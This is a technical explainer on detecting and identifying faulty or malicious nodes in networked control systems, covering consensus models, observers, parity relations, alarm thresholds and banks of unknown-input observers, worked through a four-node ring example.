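# Detecting and Identifying Misbehaving Nodes in Networked Control Systems

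## What is a misbehaving node, and how is it represented in a model of the network?

A networked control system is a control system whose sensors, controllers and actuators are in different places and exchange signals over a wired or wireless network. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) lists power grids, connected vehicles, smart buildings, water networks and robot swarms as examples. Each member of the system, called a node, works from its own measurements and what its neighbours send, and no node has all the information about the system.

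Grid operators have long used protective devices against physical faults, but smart meters and communication links have given attackers new ways in. Pirani and colleagues sort these attacks by the level they target: the control loops that regulate generation, local microgrids that run separately from the main grid, and the electricity market, where an attacker can inject false data. Vehicles form radio networks with one another, and the electronic control units inside each car form a wired network. In one attack described in the survey, the intruder entered by Bluetooth through the car radio's control unit and then reached safety-critical units.

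*Distributed Intrusion Detection for Secure Consensus Computations* (Pasqualetti, 2007) gives a simpler case. Robots have to space themselves evenly along a line, and each measures only the distance to its neighbours. If one robot drives towards an end of the line, it pushes every robot on that side ahead of it, and none of them can tell from its own measurements that anything is wrong. Whether anyone can detect a misbehaving node therefore depends on the rule the nodes follow and on what the observer measures, so a model has to contain both.

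### The model

Let the network have $n$ nodes, and let node $i$ hold one number $x_i(t)$ at step $t$: a speed, a clock reading, a position. The vector $x(t)$ collects these numbers and is the state of the network. The model has two equations:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t).$$

Each node's next value is a weighted sum of current values, plus an error if the node misbehaves. The observer receives some of the current values.

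- $A$ holds the update weights. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight that node $i$ puts on the value of node $j$, and it is zero if $j$ sends nothing to $i$. The pattern of zeros in $A$ is therefore the wiring diagram of the network.
- $B$ marks the misbehaving nodes. It has one column for each of them, with a 1 in that node's row and zeros elsewhere.
- $u(t)$ holds their errors. Each entry is the difference between the value that a misbehaving node adopts and the value that its rule prescribes.
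- $C$ picks out the values that the observer receives, and $y(t)$ is the list of those values.

*Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks* (Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo, 2010) defines a node as misbehaving if its error is non-zero at least once. The definition ignores the cause, so it covers both worn parts and sabotage. The observer knows $A$ and $C$ but neither $B$ nor $u$. Control engineers use the term "unknown input" for a signal like $u$ that acts on the system but is neither measured nor modeled.

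Because $u$ can be any signal, one model covers very different failures. *Failure Detection and Identification in Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Massoumnia, Verghese and Willsky, 1986) describes the case of a motor or valve that receives a command. If the device ignores the command, the unknown input is minus the command. If it has a constant bias, the input is that constant, and if it sticks at a value $h$, the input is $h$ minus the command. The model also covers a node that uses the wrong weights, since some choice of $u$ reproduces its values without changing $A$.

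The model can also represent a broken link. If the link from node $i$ to node $j$ garbles its messages, node $j$ computes a wrong value, and Pasqualetti and colleagues model the failure as an error of node $j$. A method built on this model finds the place where an error enters the computation, which may not be the part that needs repair.

Real systems also have noise. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (Doostmohammadian, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) adds a random term to each equation for disturbances in the process and in the measurements. The definitions below omit these terms to be exact.

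### Four nodes in a ring

A small network will serve as the running example. Four nodes form a ring, 1–2–3–4 and back to 1, and at each step every node replaces its value by the mean of its own value and its two neighbours' values. Node 1 is the observer. It has its own value and receives those of nodes 2 and 4, but nothing from node 3, which sits opposite. So

$$A = \frac{1}{3}\begin{bmatrix} 1&1&0&1\\ 1&1&1&0\\ 0&1&1&1\\ 1&0&1&1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

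If node 3 misbehaves, $B$ is the single column $(0,0,1,0)^{\mathsf T}$.

The nodes in the ring reach consensus by repeatedly averaging their neighbours' values until all agree. Vehicles can use consensus to agree on a speed, and sensors to agree on an estimate, without a central computer. The nodes are guaranteed to agree if the entries of $A$ are non-negative and each row sums to one, so that every update is a weighted average, and if after enough steps every node's value depends on the starting value of every other node. The ring meets both conditions. Because the columns of $A$ also sum to one, the nodes agree on the unweighted mean of their starting values.

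The four nodes start at 0, 3, 6 and 3, with mean 3. In the middle columns of the table, all of them follow the rule. In the right-hand columns, node 3 stays at 6 regardless of its neighbours' values.

| Step | Node 1, all follow the rule | Nodes 2 and 4 | Node 3 | Node 1, node 3 stays at 6 | Nodes 2 and 4 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
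| 2 | 2.67 | 3 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 3.67 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 3 | 3.11 | 3.33 | 4.11 | 6 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 3 | 3.00 | 5.42 | 5.59 | 6 |

One stubborn node drags the whole ring to its own value, and Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that this happens in every consensus network of this form. Suppose that node $i$ holds the constant $c$. Its error is then $u_i(t) = c - A_i x(t)$, where $A_i$ is the $i$-th row of $A$. Write $\tilde x$ for the values of all the other nodes, $Q$ for the weights that they put on each other and $R$ for the weights that they put on node $i$. Then

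$$\tilde x(t+1) = Q\,\tilde x(t) + R\,c .$$

All eigenvalues of $Q$ have magnitude less than one, so the effect of the starting values decays to zero and the other nodes converge to $(I-Q)^{-1}Rc$. Each row of $Q$ and $R$ together sums to one, which makes $(I-Q)^{-1}R$ a column of ones. Every node therefore converges to $c$, which the misbehaving node can set to any value. In the ring, the largest eigenvalue of $Q$ is $(1+\sqrt 2)/3 \approx 0.80$, so in the long run the gap between the other nodes and node 3 shrinks by about a fifth per step.

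Node 3's error shrinks to zero as the takeover proceeds. The node departs from its rule by 2 at steps 0 and 1, by 1.56 at step 2 and by 1.26 at step 3, and the error keeps shrinking because the mean that node 3 was supposed to adopt approaches 6. An observer who starts watching late sees four nodes in near-perfect agreement, each appearing to follow its rule.

The definition does not cover a node that lies only about its starting value. If node 3 enters a false starting value and then follows the rule, $u$ is always zero, but the agreed value shifts by a quarter of the difference between the false and true values. Pirani and colleagues call this a fundamental limit on every distributed algorithm that needs data held by only one node. Pasqualetti and colleagues suggest a remedy that uses information from outside the model. If the observer knows which starting values are plausible, it can reconstruct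 the initial state and check it against them.

### What the observer can work out

Node 1 never hears from node 3, yet it can compute node 3's value. Node 2 averaged its own value with those of nodes 1 and 3, so

$$x_3(0) = 3x_2(1) - x_1(0) - x_2(0) = 9 - 0 - 3 = 6 .$$

A system is observable if the outputs over a finite number of steps determine the whole state in this way. The standard test, which Doostmohammadian and colleagues give, is to stack the matrices $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ and check whether the result has rank $n$. In the ring, $C$ alone has rank 3, and adding $CA$ raises the rank to the required 4. The calculation assumes that every node follows its rule.

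Node 1 can also run the same calculation through node 4. These two routes are what the idea of connectivity measures. A vertex cut is a set of nodes whose removal separates one part of the network from another, and the connectivity $\kappa$ is the size of the smallest vertex cut. Removing one node from the ring leaves a chain of three that still hangs together. Removing nodes 2 and 4 cuts node 1 off from node 3, so $\{2,4\}$ is a vertex cut and $\kappa = 2$. By a classical theorem of Menger, $\kappa$ is also the number of routes between any two nodes that share no intermediate node, and it limits how many misbehaving nodes an observer can find. (Doostmohammadian and colleagues count the links that one must delete, not the nodes. In the ring both counts give 2.)

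### Detection and identification

Now suppose that node 2 adds 1 to its value in the first update, and so reports 4 where the rule gives 3. Node 1 calculates from node 2's report that node 3 started at 9, but still gets 6 from node 4's report. These results conflict, so node 1 has achieved detection, which means establishing *that* some node is misbehaving. Identification means establishing *which* node it is. Node 1 cannot do this yet, because node 3 may have started at 6 and node 2 added 1, or node 3 may have started at 9 and node 4 subtracted 1.

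The next messages may show which explanation is correct. If node 2 goes back to following its rule, it reports 3.33 at step 2, whereas the second explanation requires 3.67. If at most one node misbehaves, that node must then be node 2. But node 2 can also choose its later errors so that both explanations still fit the messages.

Pasqualetti and colleagues turn this into exact definitions. Write $y(x_0, u, t)$ for what the observer receives at step $t$ when the network starts from state $x_0$ and the misbehaving nodes introduce the errors $u$. The errors $u$ of a set $K_1$ of nodes are undetectable if there are starting states $x_1$ and $x_2$ with

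$$y(x_1, u, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad \text{for all } t,$$

so that a network without any misbehaviour, from a different start, would have sent the observer the same values. The errors are unidentifiable if a different set $K_2$ of nodes, with some errors $u'$ of its own, could have produced the same record:

$$y(x_1, u, t) = y(x_2, u', t) \quad \text{for all } t.$$

Every undetectable error is also unidentifiable, because the observer cannot distinguish it from no error. An unidentifiable error can still be detectable, as in the case of node 2 above. The two starting states matter because the observer does not know the network's initial state, and a misbehaving node can exploit this. In the fault-diagnosis literature, identification is usually called isolation.

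### Faulty, malicious and Byzantine nodes

The difficulty of detecting and identifying misbehaving nodes depends on what those nodes can do. A faulty node does not adapt its errors to the state of the network or to the errors of other nodes. For example, its sensor may drift, or its processor may drop a term. A malicious node may choose any error, know the whole network, the algorithm and every value in it, and collude with others, but it sends the same value to all its neighbours. A Byzantine node has the same powers and may also send different values to different neighbours. The choice between the malicious and Byzantine models depends on the communication medium. When a node broadcasts by radio, or neighbours watch a vehicle through cameras, all the neighbours receive the same signal, so the malicious model fits. When a node has a separate wire to each neighbour, it can send them different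 values, so the Byzantine model is appropriate.

Attacks also differ from faults in how their targets are chosen. Pirani and colleagues consider a network of $n$ nodes in which a single node connects two halves. A random fault hits that node with probability $1/n$, which is small in a large network, while an attacker who knows the network's structure will target it every time.

The model does not represent Byzantine nodes well, because $x(t)$ has only one entry per node. Suppose node 3 in the ring sends 9 to node 2 and its true value, 6, to node 4. Node 2 averages 0, 3 and 9 and gets 4. Node 1 then receives the same record as when node 2 itself added 1, and the error appears in the equations as node 2's, even though node 2 followed its rule. Pasqualetti and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming, as most related work does, that every node sends the same value to all its neighbours.

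The word "malicious" has different meanings in different papers. Pirani and colleagues use it in the sense given here, to describe a node's powers. Pasqualetti and colleagues use "malicious" and "Byzantine" interchangeably in their introduction, but then define a set of nodes as malicious if its input is unidentifiable and as faulty otherwise. Under that definition, a saboteur who can be identified from his errors is faulty. They define the terms this way because unidentifiable inputs have to satisfy an exact equation at every step, which, except in pathological cases, happens only when colluding nodes arrange it. The reasoning is sound, but it makes "malicious nodes cannot be identified" true by definition, so anyone who applies a theorem from one paper to the other has to check which sense it uses.

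### Where the theory came from

The methods began with single machines in aerospace engineering. Beard (1971), in *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, wanted a system that could rearrange its own controls after a component failed, which requires knowing what failed. His detection filter runs a model of the machine alongside the machine, and the filter's error signal, which later authors call the residual, shows where the failure is. He showed that one can always build a filter that detects any single failure in the observable part of the dynamics. Jones developed the method further in *Failure detection in linear systems* (1973).

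Beard's filter had to be a full-state observer, which Massoumnia and colleagues considered a severe restriction. In 1986 they allowed any linear processor of past and present signals and recast the problem geometrically, asking which directions of the state space each failure can push the system into and which of those directions a residual can be made insensitive to. They then derived conditions under which a processor can uniquely identify the failed component, both when components fail one at a time and when several fail together.

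Research on misbehaving nodes turned to consensus algorithms in 2007. Engineers had already used sensor networks running a consensus algorithm to diagnose faults in other systems, but Pasqualetti noted in his thesis that they had not considered failures of the consensus algorithm itself. Reputation schemes from ad hoc radio networks did not apply, because they judge a node by how it forwards other nodes' messages, and nodes running consensus do not forward messages. Pasqualetti modeled the misbehaving node as an unknown input, which the other nodes search for using only the values they already exchange. He showed that in a network with connectivity 2, they can detect and identify one faulty node. *Distributed intrusion detection for secure consensus computations* (Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo, 2007) presented the single-node case at the main control conference that December, and their 2010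 paper extended it to several misbehaving nodes, whether or not they collude.

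## How does an observer turn measurements into an alarm?

In the ring, node 1 exposed an error by computing node 3's value along two routes and comparing the results. An observer is an algorithm, run by a node, that makes this kind of comparison at every step. It runs a copy of the system's model, corrects the copy with the measurements, and outputs the difference between the measured and predicted values, called the residual. A separate rule decides whether the residual is large enough to raise an alarm. *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems* (2022) calls these two stages residual generation and decision making.

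### From the model to the residual

Many systems also receive commands, such as a throttle setting, which the observer knows. Let $v(t)$ be the command and let the matrix $G$ describe how it acts on the state. Write $f(t) = B\,u(t)$ for the effect of the misbehaving nodes' errors. The model becomes

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + G\,v(t) + f(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t).$$

The observer keeps an estimate $\hat x(t)$ of the state and updates it by

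$$\hat x(t+1) = A\,\hat x(t) + G\,v(t) + L\,r(t), \qquad r(t) = y(t) - C\,\hat x(t).$$

The first two terms copy the model. The third takes the residual $r(t)$, multiplies it by a gain $L$ that the designer chooses, and moves the estimate towards the measurement. Subtracting the second update from the first gives the equation for the estimation error $e(t) = x(t) - \hat x(t)$:

$$e(t+1) = (A - LC)\,e(t) + f(t), \qquad r(t) = C\,e(t).$$

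The command appears in both the system's update and the observer's, so it cancels in the error equation and a commanded acceleration does not look like a fault. The fault appears only in the real system, so it stays in the error equation and drives the residual. If every eigenvalue of $A - LC$ has magnitude below one, any starting error dies out and the residual of a healthy system goes to zero. Observability guarantees that a gain $L$ with this property exists. In the ring, the observer needs some correction because the averaging matrix has an eigenvalue of 1, so an uncorrected copy that started with the wrong mean would keep that error forever.

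For example, a system with one state might follow $x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) + f(t)$, with measurement $y = x$. With an observer gain of 0.3, the estimation error obeys $e(t+1) = 0.2\,e(t) + f(t)$. If a constant fault of 1 begins while the error is zero, the residual takes the values 1, 1.2, 1.24 and 1.248, and settles at $1/(1-0.2) = 1.25$. With a gain of 0.5, the equation becomes $e(t+1) = f(t)$, so the residual equals the fault at the previous step. Engineers call this a dead-beat observer because earlier errors and faults don't affect the residual.

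A faulty sensor affects the residual differently. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, add an error $\delta$ to the measurement. This error enters the residual directly. It also enters the estimate through the correction term, so it appears in the estimation error $x - \hat x$ with a minus sign. In the example with gain 0.3, a constant sensor error of 1 produces residuals of 1, 0.7 and 0.64, which settle at 0.625. The residual shrinks because the observer corrects its estimate towards the false reading. A higher gain strengthens this correction, and with a gain of 0.9 the residual settles at 0.36.

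### What the gain costs when there is noise

Now add a random disturbance $w(t)$ to the state, with variance 0.135, and measurement noise $\eta(t)$, with variance 0.1. The scalar example becomes

$$e(t+1) = (0.5 - L)\,e(t) + f(t) + w(t) - L\,\eta(t), \qquad r(t) = e(t) + \eta(t).$$

The correction adds measurement noise to the estimate in proportion to the gain. The residual's variance is $(0.1L^2 + 0.135)/(1-(0.5-L)^2) + 0.1$, which gives the following values.

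| Gain | Steps until a starting error of 1 falls below 0.01 | Settled residual, constant fault of 1 | Standard deviation of residual | Settled residual in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2.00 | 0.53 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 1.2 |

For these noise levels, 0.3 is the gain of the Kalman filter, the observer that minimises the variance of the estimation error. Murguia and Ruths give the formula for this gain, $L = APC^{\mathsf T}(CPC^{\mathsf T} + R)^{-1}$, where $P$ is the variance of the estimation error and $R$ is the variance of the measurement noise. Here $P = 0.15$ and $R = 0.1$, so $L = 0.5 \times 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.3$.

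The Kalman filter has the least noisy residual, but an observer with no correction has the best ratio of fault to noise because the fault accumulates in its estimation error. However, a small constant error in the model accumulates in the same way and looks like a fault. The Kalman filter also makes the residuals at different steps independent, so the tests below can have exact false-alarm rates.

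The dead-beat observer has the opposite strengths. According to lecture slides from Linköping University (2005), it has the minimum detection delay. In this example, though, every gain gives a residual of 1 one step after the fault begins, so the dead-beat observer does not respond earlier. It does settle sooner, and its residual returns to zero one step after the fault ends. The gain changes both the signal and the noise, so it makes little sense to choose the gain before considering the threshold. *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems* therefore aims to design the gain and threshold together.

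### Parity relations: a test without a running estimate

One can also test the measurements against the model directly. Gustafsson (2005), in *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, stacks the last $\ell$ measurements in a vector $Y$, the commands in $V$ and the faults in $F$. Without noise, the model then gives

$$Y = \mathcal{O}\,x(t-\ell+1) + H_v V + H_f F ,$$

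where $\mathcal O$ is the stack $C, CA, \dots, CA^{\ell-1}$ from the observability test, and $H_v$ and $H_f$ record how earlier commands and faults reach later measurements. The state at the start of the window is unknown. The designer therefore chooses a matrix $W$ with $W^{\mathsf T}\mathcal O = 0$, which removes it:

$$r(t) = W^{\mathsf T}(Y - H_v V) = W^{\mathsf T} H_f F .$$

Each row of this equation is a parity relation, a combination of measurements and commands that equals zero as long as the model holds. In the scalar example with a window of two steps, $\mathcal O = (1, 0.5)^{\mathsf T}$ and $W = (-0.5, 1)^{\mathsf T}$, so the residual is $y(t) - 0.5\,y(t-1)$.

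An observable system with $n$ states and $p$ measurements per step has $\ell p - n$ independent parity relations, provided the window is long enough. Node 1 in the ring receives three values per step, so a two-step window gives $6 - 4 = 2$ relations. One checks node 1's own averaging. The other is the comparison of the two routes:

$$3\,[x_2(t) - x_4(t)] - [x_2(t-1) - x_4(t-1)] = 0 .$$

When node 2 added 1 to its value, the left-hand side was 3. When node 3 stayed at 6, the left-hand side remained zero throughout the takeover, because nodes 2 and 4 both used the same value from node 3 in their averages.

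A window of three steps has five relations, and some of them do respond to node 3. Node 1 can work out $x_3(t-1)$ from node 2's latest message, and it can also work out the value that node 3 should have adopted at that step. The difference is

$$\big[3x_2(t) - x_1(t-1) - x_2(t-1)\big] - \tfrac13\big[3x_2(t-1) - x_1(t-2) + x_4(t-2)\big].$$

In the run where node 3 stays at 6, the first bracket at step 2 is 6 and the second term is 4. The difference, 2, equals node 3's departure from its rule at step 0. Node 1 cannot detect that departure before step 2, because node 3's value takes two steps to reach node 1.

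The two methods are close relatives. The dead-beat observer in the scalar example predicts $0.5\,y(t-1)$, so its residual *is* the parity relation. Patton and Chen (1991), in *Robust Fault Detection Using Eigenstructure Assignment*, found the same equivalence for dead-beat observers whose residual is decoupled from disturbances. With the gain of 0.3, the residual is the parity relation passed through a filter:

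$$r(t) = 0.2\,r(t-1) + \big[y(t) - 0.5\,y(t-1)\big].$$

This is a special case of a general result in *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026), which states that every observer-based residual is one basic residual passed through some stable filter. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) gives formulas for the reverse construction, from parity relations to an observer. The conditions are stricter if the residual must also estimate the size of the fault.

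Gustafsson calls a Kalman filter and a parity relation "more or less equivalent" when they use the same window and there is no unknown disturbance. The Kalman filter's residual is then the parity residual with the least variance.

The plain parity method does not account for noise. Gustafsson simulated an electric motor with two residuals, each designed to respond to only one of two faults. They separated the faults perfectly until he added slight measurement noise, which disturbed them badly. Weighting the residuals by the noise covariance, with a two-step window, reduced the chance of confusing the faults to 0.5%. A speed sensor with ten times the noise variance raised that chance to 5%. A longer window could lower it again but would delay the diagnosis.

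### From the residual to the alarm

*Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (2022), a study of an X-ray laser, notes that such disturbances keep the residual of a real system from ever being exactly zero. The decision rule therefore has to distinguish residuals that noise can explain from those it cannot. The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever the residual's magnitude exceeds a fixed threshold.

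The next table applies this rule to the scalar example with the Kalman gain, where the residual has a standard deviation of 0.5. A constant fault of 1 shifts the residual by 1.25, and a fault of 0.4 shifts it by 0.5. The waits are averages, counted from when the residual has settled, with one sample per second.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | False-alarm rate per sample | False alarms per day | Mean wait, fault of 1 | Mean wait, fault of 0.4 |
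|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2) | 4.6% | 3,900 | 1.4 s | 6 s |
| 1.5 (3) | 0.27% | 233 | 3.2 s | 44 s |
| 2.0 (4) | 0.006% | 5.5 | 15 s | 12 min |
| 2.5 (5) | 0.00006% | one in 20 days | 2.7 min | 8.8 h |

The average run length, which is the expected number of samples between false alarms, is one divided by the false-alarm rate. At three standard deviations the rate is 0.27%, so the average run length is 370 samples, the figure that SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* also gives. With one sample per second, an operator monitoring a single residual would face a false alarm about every six minutes. A network of a hundred nodes, each with its own residual, would produce some 23,000 false alarms a day.

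A higher threshold delays detection of a persistent fault and can miss a brief one entirely. If the fault of 1 lasts a single step, the residual rises by two standard deviations and falls back almost at once, and a threshold of three standard deviations misses it about five times in six.

The false-alarm rate alone does not describe a detector, because the probability of detecting a fault depends on the fault's size. In the example, a threshold of three standard deviations detects a fault of 1 in only 31% of samples, and a fault of 0.4 in 2.3%. Doostmohammadian and colleagues list a "detection probability" of 95.4% and 99.7% for thresholds of two and three standard deviations, but those figures are the probability that a *healthy* residual stays below the threshold, which equals one minus the false-alarm rate.

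With several sensors, the chi-squared test combines all components of the residual into one number,

$$z(t) = r(t)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,r(t),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the healthy residual. Dividing by $\Sigma$ gives a noisy sensor less weight and accounts for correlations between sensors. If the noise is Gaussian and there is no fault, $z$ follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of sensors $p$. The threshold then depends only on $p$ and the chosen false-alarm rate. At 5% it is 3.84 for one component, 5.99 for two and 9.49 for four. With one sensor the test is the same as a fixed threshold, since $z > 9$ means that the residual exceeds three standard deviations.

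These thresholds give the intended false-alarm rate only if their assumptions hold. When Gustafsson computed a four-component residual from recorded data instead of a model, he needed a threshold of 14.1 rather than 9.49, and still had 6.2% false alarms. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) points out that even a correct rate holds only in the long run. With a threshold of three standard deviations and one sample per second, an operator should expect about ten false alarms an hour, give or take three, so an attacker who adds one or two more would not stand out.

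### Using the history of the residual

Both tests use one sample at a time, so they are weak at detecting small, persistent errors. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) instead sums $z$ over the last $\ell$ steps. Without a fault, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with $p\ell$ degrees of freedom, so the threshold is easy to compute. In the scalar example with a ten-step window, a threshold of 26.9 keeps the false-alarm rate at 0.27%. Once the window has filled with faulty data, the fault of 0.4 raises the average sum from 10 to 20. The chance of an alarm at each step is then about 18%, compared with 2.3% when testing one sample at a time. The alarm may continue for some steps after the fault ends.

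The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, has no fixed window. It keeps a running total

$$S(t) = \max\big(0,\; S(t-1) + z(t) - b\big)$$

and raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, after which it starts again from zero. The bias $b$ has to be larger than the average of $z$ in a healthy system, because otherwise the total grows without any fault. Murguia and Ruths prove that a bias above the number of sensors is enough to keep it bounded.

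With one sensor, $z$ averages 1 in a healthy system. If $b = 1.5$, the total then tends to fall by 0.5 per step and stays near zero. The fault of 0.4 doubles the average of $z$ to 2, so the total climbs by 0.5 per step and passes a threshold of 10 after about 20 steps. The fault of 1 raises the average to 7.25, and the total passes the threshold in two or three steps.

The bias also determines how large a fault must be for the total to grow steadily. In this example, a fault below about 0.28 leaves the average of $z$ under 1.5, so the total keeps drifting back to zero and an alarm occurs only by chance. A smaller bias would let the test detect smaller faults but make the total more sensitive to errors in the estimated noise.

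Once the bias is chosen, the threshold $\tau$ follows from the acceptable false-alarm rate, though there is no exact formula for it. Murguia and Ruths divide the range from zero to $\tau$ into small intervals, treat the total as a Markov chain that jumps between them, and compute the average number of steps before it first crosses $\tau$. They then adjust $\tau$ until this average run length matches the acceptable false-alarm rate. Documentation from SAS, a statistical software company, describes the same aim for CUSUM charts in general, which is a long average run length without a shift and a short one after a shift.

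No decision rule can detect a fault that leaves the residual at zero. In Gustafsson's simulation of an F-16 aircraft, an offset in the altitude sensor had this effect because no other sensor measured height. The detector flagged the offset in 5% of cases, the same as its false-alarm rate.

### Why one residual cannot name the culprit

In the ring, comparing the two routes gives 3 whether node 2 adds 1 or node 4 subtracts 1, so a better threshold would not help distinguish the two cases.

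A residual with several components also has a direction, and different faults may push it in different directions. Gustafsson attributes an alarm to the fault whose direction is closest to that of the observed residual. This works when the directions are far apart. In the F-16 simulation, a fault in the forward-acceleration actuator and one in the forward-speed sensor pushed the residual in nearly the same direction, and he calculated a 40% chance of mistaking one for the other.

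*Fault detection and isolation for linear structured systems* (Jia, Trentelman and Camlibel, 2020) gives an exact condition for one observer to separate all the possible faults, even when several occur at once. Let $B_i$ be the column of $B$ for node $i$, and let $v_i$ be the first non-zero vector in the sequence $CB_i, CAB_i, CA^2B_i, \dots$, which is the first effect of the node's error on the measurements. Such an observer exists exactly when the vectors $v_i$ are linearly independent.

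Node 1's measurements in the ring fail this test. The vector is $(0,1,0)$ for node 2, $(0,0,1)$ for node 4 and $(0,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ for node 3, one third of the sum of the other two. An error of node 3 therefore first appears in the residual just as simultaneous errors of nodes 2 and 4 would. The three directions differ, so node 1 can identify the misbehaving node if there is only one, but this requires residuals that exploit the difference. These usually come from several unknown-input observers, each with a residual that one particular node's errors cannot affect.

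## How can a bank of observers tell which node has failed?

An unknown-input observer estimates the state of the network no matter what error one suspected node introduces. Node 1 in the ring can run one such observer for node 2 and another for node 4. If node 3 is the suspect, node 1 cannot estimate the whole state, but it can still compute a residual that node 3's errors do not affect. Node 1 therefore has one residual for each of its three suspects. If node 2 misbehaves, the residual for node 2 stays at zero, while the other two become nonzero because their calculation assumes that node 2 follows its update rule. Node 1 identifies the misbehaving node by finding the residual that is still zero.

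### How the suspect's error drops out

Let $E$ be the column of $B$ that belongs to the suspected node, and let $d(t)$ be that node's error. The model is then

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + G\,v(t) + E\,d(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t).$$

An ordinary observer cannot include $d$ in its copy of the model, so $d$ ends up in the estimation error. The remedy is to take part of the estimate straight from the current measurement. Shames, Teixeira and colleagues, in *Distributed Fault Detection for Interconnected Second-Order Systems with Applications to Power Networks*, use the continuous-time version of this observer:

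$$q(t+1) = F\,q(t) + T G\,v(t) + K\,y(t), \qquad \hat x(t) = q(t) + H\,y(t).$$

The vector $q$ is the observer's internal state, and the designer chooses the matrices $F$, $T$, $K$ and $H$. Setting $H=0$, $T=I$ and $F=A-KC$ gives the ordinary observer.

Set $T = I - HC$. The estimation error is then $e(t) = x(t) - \hat x(t) = T x(t) - q(t)$, and substituting the two updates gives

$$e(t+1) = F\,e(t) + (TA - KC - FT)\,x(t) + TE\,d(t).$$

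The command $v$ cancels. The designer can always remove the second term by picking any gain $K_1$ and setting $F = TA - K_1C$ and $K = K_1 + FH$. The third term vanishes if $TE = 0$, or equivalently $HCE = E$. That leaves $e(t+1) = F\,e(t)$, so the suspect's error no longer affects the estimate. An error $u_j$ of another node $j$ still affects it through the term $T B_j\,u_j(t)$.

For node 2 in the ring, $H$ copies node 2's reported value into the estimate, and $T$ deletes node 2's row from $A$. The observer uses the reported values because nodes 1 and 3 average them, but it does not rely on node 2 having computed them correctly.

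### When such an observer exists

The equation $HCE = E$ has a solution exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}(CE) = \operatorname{rank}(E).$$

For a single suspect, this means $CE \neq 0$, so the error must affect the measurements as soon as it changes the state. When $C$ only selects node values, the observer must receive the suspect's own value.

The second condition is that the designer can make $F$ stable, so that a wrong starting estimate fades. The gain $K_1$ can move the eigenvalues of $TA - K_1C$, except for those that belong to motions the measurements do not reveal. These fixed eigenvalues are called zeros, and each stands for a motion of the state that a suitable error $d$ can hide completely from the sensors. If such a motion decays, the observer can ignore it, because its estimate becomes right anyway. If the motion persists or grows, the state can move away from the estimate while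 every measurement reads zero, and no observer can follow it. In discrete time the condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix}\lambda I - A & E\\ C & 0\end{bmatrix} = n + \operatorname{rank}(E) \quad \text{for all } |\lambda| \ge 1 .$$

Both conditions hold for node 2 in the ring. Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 4 stay at zero. Node 4 follows its rule, so node 3 must be at zero too, and there is no hidden motion.

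### Which residual should react to which fault

The designer still has to decide which faults each residual should respond to. Massoumnia and colleagues describe a bank by a table with a row for each residual and a column for each fault, where an entry is 1 if the fault affects the residual and 0 otherwise. Every column must contain at least one 1, or the bank could not detect that fault, and no two columns may be equal, or it could not tell those two faults apart.

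In a dedicated bank, each residual responds to only one fault, so the bank can identify several simultaneous faults. In a generalized bank, each residual responds to every fault except one. Shames and colleagues use this second design, and their rule identifies node $k$ as faulty if residual $k$ is below its threshold and every other residual is at or above its own. When two nodes fail together, every residual responds, so the bank detects a fault but cannot locate it. A designer can add observers that are each insensitive to faults at a pair of nodes, but the bank then grows combinatorially.

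The ring cannot support a dedicated bank. A residual that reacts only to node 2 would have to ignore errors of nodes 3 and 4. But checking node 2's average requires node 3's value, and apart from node 2 itself, only node 4 sends node 1 information about node 2. If nodes 3 and 4 may both be wrong, node 1 has nothing to compare node 2 with. Errors in all three nodes can even cancel in everything node 1 receives. If node 3 adds 3 to its value, and nodes 2, 3 and 4 each subtract 1 at the next step, node 1 receives the same values as it would without any error.

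Massoumnia and colleagues show that, if all coefficients are arbitrary numbers, a dedicated bank almost always exists as long as there are no more faults than measurements or states. The ring meets this condition, with three possible faults, three measurements and four states, but the positions of the zeros in its matrices rule out a dedicated bank.

A bank can also use fewer residuals than faults. With a binary code, three residuals can identify any one of six faults, because each fault moves a different combination of them. Massoumnia and colleagues warn that using fewer residuals makes wrong diagnoses more likely. In their example, fault 3 moves residuals 1 and 2, while fault 2 moves only residual 2. If residual 1 stays below its threshold when fault 3 occurs, the fault is misidentified as fault 2. A generalized bank fails more safely, because if one residual that should have moved stays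 below its threshold, two residuals are below threshold, and that pattern matches no single fault.

### The bank for the ring

Under the hypothesis that node 2 is unreliable, node 1 rebuilds node 3's value from node 4's messages alone:

$$z(t) = 3x_4(t+1) - x_1(t) - x_4(t).$$

It then tests whether the rebuilt values follow node 3's rule:

$$z(t+1) = \tfrac13\,[\,x_2(t) + z(t) + x_4(t)\,].$$

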